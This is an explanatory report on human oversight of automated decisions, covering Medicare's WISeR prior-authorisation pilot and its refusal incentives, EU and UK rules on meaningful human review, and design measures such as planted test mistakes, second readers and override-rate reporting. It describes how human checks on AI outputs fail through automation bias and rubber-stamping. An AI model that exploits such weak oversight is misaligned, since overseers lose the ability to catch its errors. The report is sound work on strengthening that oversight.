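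*WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the 62% approval rate to the AI and the 84% rate to human review. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) says more cautiously that the rate rose after physicians reviewed requests that had not received initial authorisation, and warns that the figures cover a short period in one state. PYMNTS refers to approval "on the first submission". If some doctors sent missing documents before the second decision, part of the increase reflects better paperwork, and the software may have been right to hold those requests back. Cohere's chief medical officer expected approval rates to rise as doctors learned what to submit, which suggests that documents were at least part of the problem.

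Even on the simplest reading, 58% is not an error rate for the AI. The software cannot refuse anyone, so when it does not approve a request it may only be passing an unclear case to a clinician, as the rules intend. Nor is 58% the clinicians' correction rate, because nobody knows how many of the 380 requests deserved approval. Two very different situations would produce the same percentages:

| Per 1,000 requests | Clinicians always right | Clinicians too deferential |
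|---|---|---|
| Not approved at first | 380 | 380 |
| Of these, met Medicare's criteria | 220 | 320 |
| Approved after review | 220 | 220 |
| Wrongly refused | 0 | 100 |
| Correction rate | 100% | 69% |

The figures show that review changed many outcomes, since the rate would have stayed at 62% if clinicians had signed a refusal in every case the software flagged as doubtful. This result is better than one might have predicted from the mammography study, though the reviewers in Texas may have had new evidence, which the radiologists did not.

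Clinicians do not review the other 620 requests, so they cannot catch errors in them. The rules require a clinician to look at refusals, and CMS wants automatic approval "wherever possible". Cohere says it approves most online requests in real time, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*. If 5% of the 620 did not meet Medicare's criteria, 31 patients in every 1,000 would get a treatment that officials regard as wasteful and possibly harmful. CMS says it audits the companies' decisions, which could reveal such cases.

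Approvals in Ohio may not have reflected any AI judgement. EFF found records showing that Innovaccer, the company there, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve everything automatically until the software was ready. An analyst who compared approval rates between states without knowing this might have concluded that Ohio's software used looser criteria.

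### Paid for refusals

The companies earn money when a refusal stands. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment by taking the average Medicare spending on the treatment in that region, then applying a discount, the company's payment rate and an adjustment for quality. EFF said when it sued that the companies can receive as much as 20% of the savings.

Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 and the company gets the full 20%. Ignoring the discount, a refusal that stands earns the company $200 and an approval earns nothing. A poor quality score lowers payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the guide that EFF obtained, so even the worst-scoring company would get $180 for the refusal.

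CMS argues that WISeR's design discourages wrongful refusals. The company receives nothing if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or the patient wins an appeal, it is paid at most once per patient for a treatment, and it bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS can also withhold payment or end the contract. Most of these deterrents work only if someone challenges the refusal. The health research group KFF found that in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of refusals in 2023. They won about 82% of those appeals, so appeals overturned roughly one refusal in ten. Unlimited resubmission should make reversals more common under WISeR, at least for doctors with enough staff to keep resubmitting.

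The clinician who is supposed to correct the software works on the company's behalf. Automation bias would lead that clinician to agree when the software withholds approval, and the payment scheme gives the company a reason to tolerate wrong refusals. Wrong approvals cost the company a fee, so it has more commercial reason to look for errors among the approvals than among the refusals.

It is still unclear whether the money has influenced decisions. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved, compared with an 84% approval rate in Texas. But the mix of treatments and some coverage rules differ between regions, and refusals for missing documents are counted together with refusals on medical grounds. The comparison with Medicare Advantage, where insurers approve about 92% of requests, is also loose because officials chose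 the WISeR treatments for being prone to misuse.

### What came out, and what Medicare did

EFF requested records on 29 January 2026, including any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations. *Digital advocacy org sues Medicare for access to AI model records* (Courthouse News) reports that CMS did not answer in time, and EFF sued in March. CMS released documents in batches. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that EFF published more than 800 further pages on 27 October.

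The October letters show CMS acting on complaints within weeks of the launch. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes them:

| Company | What CMS raised in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal not working by an extended deadline |
| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
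| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its problems had not affected clinical review. CMS also demanded that Innovaccer provide a plan to correct its failures, and threatened to withhold payment. In April, CMS postponed two of the treatments on the list.

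These are mostly administrative failures, and Hanson points out that the letters do not show whether any patient lost necessary care. They still matter for human review, because a doctor can't easily contest a refusal that arrives as a blank letter. Only the letter to Virtix mentions the decisions themselves. EFF says important questions about the companies' AI remain unanswered.

Even a successful challenge can come too late to prevent harm. A report from the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell describes a Washington man whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. The reviewers refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. His case would count as a corrected error in a tally of overrides.

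Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre responsible for the pilot, told the Washington Post that some difference from Medicare Advantage was to be expected at the outset. A spokesman said that clinicians oversee all the AI's decisions and that poor performance would have consequences. *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that when Think Global Health asked the companies in Oklahoma and Texas for refusal rates, both referred it to CMS. In June, members of Congress asked CMS for figures by state, including how many of the discussions between clinicians involved a reviewer from the relevant specialty. They wrote that doctors had waited up to 90 minutes on the phone to schedule a discussion (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026).

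GAO, the congressional watchdog, decided in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. Hanson quotes GAO's finding that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies for some claims. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December 2026.

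## How human review is arranged so that it works

Medicare allows only a clinician to refuse a request, but its rule does not specify what the clinician must look at, for how long, or how to detect a clinician who always agrees with the system. European and British law cover the reviewer's position and powers in more detail, though neither requires much measurement of the results.

### What the law asks for

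Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, gives most of the duties to the provider, which must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reverse any output and stop the system with a button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise their work.

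Remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the system must log who they were. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields most likely to use such searches, if they consider it disproportionate.

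The Act calls for systems that people can oversee "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not expressly require anyone to measure the share they do catch.

Under the chapter *Rights of the data subject* in the UK's data protection law, a decision is solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates this wording to 5 February 2026 and describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation that lets software make a significant decision alone must inform the person, hear their objections, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention if they want it. These four safeguards do not apply if its staff are meaningfully involved, so the organisation has a strong incentive to claim that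 they are.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, contains the current test. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision early enough to affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

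The reviewer should check the decision made about every person, and the organisation should keep a record of each check. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the other decisions with no human involvement. The test for meaningful involvement could still change. Ministers can define the term by regulation, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November.

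Leaving people out of decisions altogether can lead to large fines. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without human involvement, and the company told drivers too little about it. Uber has appealed. A regulator would find it harder to prove a case against a company whose staff click "confirm" on every deactivation.

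### Judging before looking

Hiding the system's output until reviewers have recorded their own judgement can keep them from copying it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with two similar designs, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. The three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

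Professionals may become more sceptical of good advice too. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings before seeing the tool's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They did not take longer, which is surprising because this arrangement requires somebody to do the whole job on every case.

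A reviewer who disagrees with the system more often can leave more errors in the final decisions. The reviewer in the earlier example cut a system's 500 errors in 10,000 cases to 390. If judging first raised the correction rate from 60% to 70% and the wrong-override rate from 2% to 3%, 150 of the system's errors would remain and the reviewer would add 285, for a total of 435 instead of 390. Judging first therefore suits decisions in which a wrong override does little harm.

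### Telling reviewers where the system fails

A reviewer who knows which kinds of case a system tends to get wrong can focus her scrutiny on them. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people short descriptions of how accurate an AI was on particular kinds of case. Their 225 participants worked on fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was accurate.

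Later results are mixed. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people rules about when to trust an AI, which raised their accuracy at finding traffic lights in blurred pictures by about 5% but helped less with answering questions. These experiments were short and had low stakes, but they suggest that the specimen entry about patients without fever would be more useful to a nurse than a general statement about accuracy, if she sees it when she needs it.

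General warnings about automation bias may help less. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, participants who had learned about the bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions from the automation, but were no better at noticing events it had failed to flag. The awareness that Article 14 calls for might therefore not help a nurse much when an alert fails to go off.

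*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a warning specific to the individual case. An imagined hiring system transcribes recorded interviews and scores the answers. Poor sound causes more transcription errors, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A tool therefore shows the hiring manager the sound quality and transcription error rate for each applicant, and the manager ignores the score if they are bad.

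Most of the effort goes into finding the system's error modes and keeping the descriptions of them current. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate version of a system can make its users' decisions worse if it makes errors in cases where they have learned to trust it. If a provider announces only that average accuracy has improved after an update, reviewers may keep watching for the old errors.

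### Which cases a person sees, and for how long

Many organisations cannot carefully review every case. They can let the system handle the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to people. Suppose the least certain 2,000 of the 10,000 cases contain 300 of the 500 errors. The same reviewer would correct 180 of those and add 34, leaving 354 errors overall. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would leave 390 errors and take five times as much work.

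The other 200 errors are in cases that no one reviews. If the sepsis alert gives a feverless 80-year-old a score of 15 out of 100, the score will look like a confident prediction that she is well, and a rule that sends scores between 50 and 60 to a doctor will leave her out. Before relying on such a rule, the hospital needs to check whether the system's high-confidence errors fall mainly on one group. In Britain, any significant decisions left unreviewed would also count as solely automated, so the people affected would be entitled to the four safeguards.

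The best evidence for giving riskier cases more human review comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Software rated the risk of each examination, then one radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the highest-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination. According to results published in 2025 on nearly 106,000 women, radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with 44% fewer readings. False positives were about equally common in both groups. Radiologists in the software group could also see what the software had marked, so the routing alone may not explain the improvement.

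Reviewing fewer cases saves time, and some of that time can go to the difficult ones. Reviewing 10,000 cases for six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, while reviewing 2,000 for fifteen minutes each takes 500. More time does seem to help. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people given more time were less influenced by an AI's wrong predictions. In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload but doesn't specify a number. The right number depends on how long it takes to read a file.

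A deployer can also impose a minimum review time by locking the "confirm" button until that time has passed. This would rule out the 1.2-second reviews reported at Cigna, though a reviewer could still wait without examining the case. Limiting the daily caseload is more expensive but probably works better, because it removes a reason to hurry. It will achieve little if managers still reward speed, and Gaube and colleagues list targets that favour quick acceptance among the things that undermine oversight.

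### A second reader

If each reviewer misses 40% of errors, two independent reviewers should both miss only 16%. The effect on total errors depends on how their disagreements are resolved. The table compares four rules for doing this, applied to the same 10,000 cases.

| | System's errors that remain | Errors added | Total | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 190 | 390 | 10,000 |
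| Two, and either can override | 80 | 376 | 456 | 20,000 |
| Two, and both must agree to override | 320 | 4 | 324 | 20,000 |
| Two, and a third settles disagreements | 176 | 11 | 187 | about 20,600 |

The AI Act's rule on biometric matches works like the second row, because either person can block a match by not confirming it. This rule produces the most errors in total, but they are mostly lost leads. It also confirms the fewest wrong matches, which is what matters to the people in the database. For loans or benefits, adding a third reader gives a much better result with only 600 extra readings.

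All these figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both have seen the same wrong output. In Skitka and colleagues' flight task, pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss what the automation missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Knowing that a colleague will check can also make each person less careful. Gaube and colleagues wrote down who was responsible for what in their hiring example and found that two official overseers might each leave the problem to the other. The second reader should at least not see the first one's answer, and preferably not the system's either, so that the deployer isn't paying for a second opinion that adds little to the first.

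### Planted mistakes

Airport security staff look at thousands of harmless bags for every one containing a weapon. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. People reviewing a system that is rarely wrong face a similar problem, because the errors they are looking for are also rare.

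Many airports respond by using software that adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns right away whether he caught or missed it. These test images make threats less rare and measure each screener's performance, but they test only one step of the process, reading X-rays. In 2015, years after airports began using them, undercover investigators reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, and at least one of those failures happened during a body search.

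A bank could do the same by putting an old application whose correct outcome it knows in an officer's queue with the wrong recommendation. It would have to remove the case before sending a letter. Planting a fictitious emergency on a night ward would be dangerous, but a hospital could add stored scans to a radiologist's list. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

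A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of mistakes reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50 planted mistakes, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 72%. If they catch 120 of 200, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. The deployer also needs to plant some correct outputs that look doubtful, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every planted mistake.

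The measured catch rate will be too high if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. Past errors that caused complaints or harm are a good source of mistakes to plant, but types of error that are still undiscovered can't be planted.

### Outputs that nobody questioned

Most undiscovered errors are among the outputs that reviewers accepted or never opened. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, a British regulator, looked at how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers believed that the software only supported their managers' decisions. In one case study, the software marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on the green candidates and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject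 them.

The manager hardly looks at red candidates, so the software's mistakes about them would show up in a random sample but not in the overrides. Suppose the software marks 600 applicants red, and a recruiter reads a random 100 of their applications without seeing the colours. This would take her one or two days. If she finds eight who should have had an interview, about 48 of the 600 probably should have, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 90. The other 500 still won't have had a human decision in the ICO's sense, but the employer can judge from the sample whether they need one.

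Reviewers should also learn what happened afterwards. A nurse who never hears about the patients the alert missed has no reason to doubt it when it doesn't go off. The hospital could send each ward a monthly list of confirmed sepsis cases, with each patient's score at the time and what staff did. Gaube and colleagues name feedback on past outcomes as one way to help overseers interpret what they see.

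This kind of feedback is incomplete when a decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome. A bank finds out which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its officers will hear mainly about loans they should have refused. That could make them more cautious but no more accurate. Reviewing a sample of refusals with extra evidence, such as the carpenter's invoices, would partly correct the imbalance.

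### Permission to stop the system

The AI Act requires the deployer, as an organisation, to suspend a risky system, but the person most likely to notice the risk is often a junior member of staff. Articles 14 and 26 give overseers the means and authority to intervene, but neither protects an employee from a manager who thinks she stopped the system for no good reason. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO said that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the output.

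There is little experimental evidence on whether such a promise changes behaviour. The closest evidence comes from European aviation, where reports increased under rules that protect honest reporters. However, reporting a problem is a smaller step than stopping the work.

Stopping a system is also easier when there is a fallback. Suppose a bank's system handles 200 applications a day and its officers could manage 60 without it. Suspending the system for ten working days would leave 1,400 people waiting, and an officer who knows this will hesitate to suspend it. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and on how long to use it while developers fix the fault. The bank might bring in staff from other branches, or keep using the system for applicants with regular salaries while staff handle the rest.

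### The layers above the reviewer

Because some faults appear only across many decisions, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers look at many cases over days or weeks and can retrain the system or change how people use it. Compliance overseers check that everyone meets legal and contractual duties.

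One example is air traffic control, where AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast each aircraft's path, warn of possible collisions and recommend ways to avoid them.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Predictions, alerts, radar, each controller's workload | Accept, change or override a recommendation, switch off a faulty tool, split a busy sector |
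| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, developers | Error patterns across sectors, logs, replays of incidents | Find the cause, retrain the model, change procedures |
| Compliance | Internal safety and audit staff | Audit findings, incident reports, gaps in the records | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend a system |

Suppose an air traffic controller notices that the software expects one type of aircraft to climb faster than it does, and she overrides its recommendation. If controllers in three other sectors do the same, none of them can see the pattern from their own screen. A supervisor can see it by comparing their reports, and an engineer can use the logs of wind estimates and aircraft performance to help find the cause. Changes to the software often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. Outside regulators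 receive reports of serious incidents and can change the certification rules for everybody.

Each layer of review needs information from the layer below and the authority to change something that layer cannot. A hospital could do this by letting nurses flag suspicious scores and having a safety team that can change the threshold and receives a monthly count of missed cases, broken down by patients' age and whether they had a fever. If nobody reads the log of nurses' overrides, the hospital in practice has only one layer of review.

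The air traffic example is a description by specialists and does not measure how many accidents the layers prevent. Air traffic control also has advantages that a bank lacks, including highly trained staff, strict certification and, in many organisations, a basic backup system sufficient to land every aircraft safely. Even so, Gaube and colleagues warn that the division of responsibilities between controllers and supervisors can be unclear and that heavy workloads can defeat the controllers' oversight.

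### What a low override rate means

The ICO expects organisations to log every override and the reasons for it. The easiest figure to calculate from such a log is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers replace. A rate of 2% could describe either of these situations:

| Per 10,000 cases | Good system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 200 | 1,000 |
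| Errors corrected | 180 | 180 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Correction rate | 90% | 18% |
| Errors remaining | 40 | 840 |

Planting mistakes would distinguish the two groups of reviewers, because the first should catch about 90% of them and the second about 18%. Checking the overrides would not, because 90% of them were right in both cases. A sample of accepted outputs then shows how many are wrong, about 0.2% in the first case and 8.4% in the second.

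According to Data Protection Report, in 2019 the ICO wanted reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because a company that judged reviewers by agreement alone would push them to override correct outputs, and with a good system most of those overrides would do harm.

Override rates by group can mislead in the same way. Suppose loan officers start reviewing the refusals made by the carpenter's bank. The system refuses 700 people with regular pay, 100 of them wrongly, and 300 people with irregular pay, 200 of them wrongly. The bank could publish this:

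| | Specimen report on human review |
|---|---|
| Refusals reviewed | 1,000 of 1,000, all before the bank told the applicant |
| Overrides | 50 (5%). Regular pay: 35 of 700. Irregular pay: 15 of 300 |
| Planted wrong refusals caught | Regular pay: 18 of 50. Irregular pay: 4 of 50 |
| Planted correct refusals reversed | 1 of 50 |
| Errors in a sample of refusals that officers upheld | Regular pay: 7 of 70. Irregular pay: 19 of 30 |
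| Time per case | Median 4 minutes, with 22% of cases under 1 minute |
| Suspensions | None. Officers requested one in March, and the credit manager refused it |

Officers overrode the same share of refusals, 5%, for people with regular pay and people with irregular pay. But they caught 36% of the planted mistakes in the first group and only 8% in the second, apparently because they trusted the income estimate. The sample is consistent with this. The bank now knows that it should either show officers the deposits behind each estimate or stop using the estimate for people with irregular pay.

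Producing these extra figures takes fairly little time. Officers need ten hours to review 150 planted cases at four minutes each, and re-examining 100 upheld refusals at 20 minutes each takes another 33 hours. Preparing realistic cases would add to that, and a small lender might have to spread the test over a year or share it with other lenders.

The bank should publish more than the average time per case, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of instant ones. A report of no suspensions is as ambiguous as a low override rate. It could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to suspend the system, so the bank should also publish the suspension requests that managers refused.

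Publishing the share of planted mistakes that loan officers catch would give the bank a reason to plant easy ones. To limit this, an auditor or a team outside the lending department should choose the cases, mostly from real past errors, and keep them secret until the test is over. The bank should publish totals for the whole team rather than scores for named officers, because an officer who expects her own catch rate to be published may well start overriding the AI system in any case that looks like a test.
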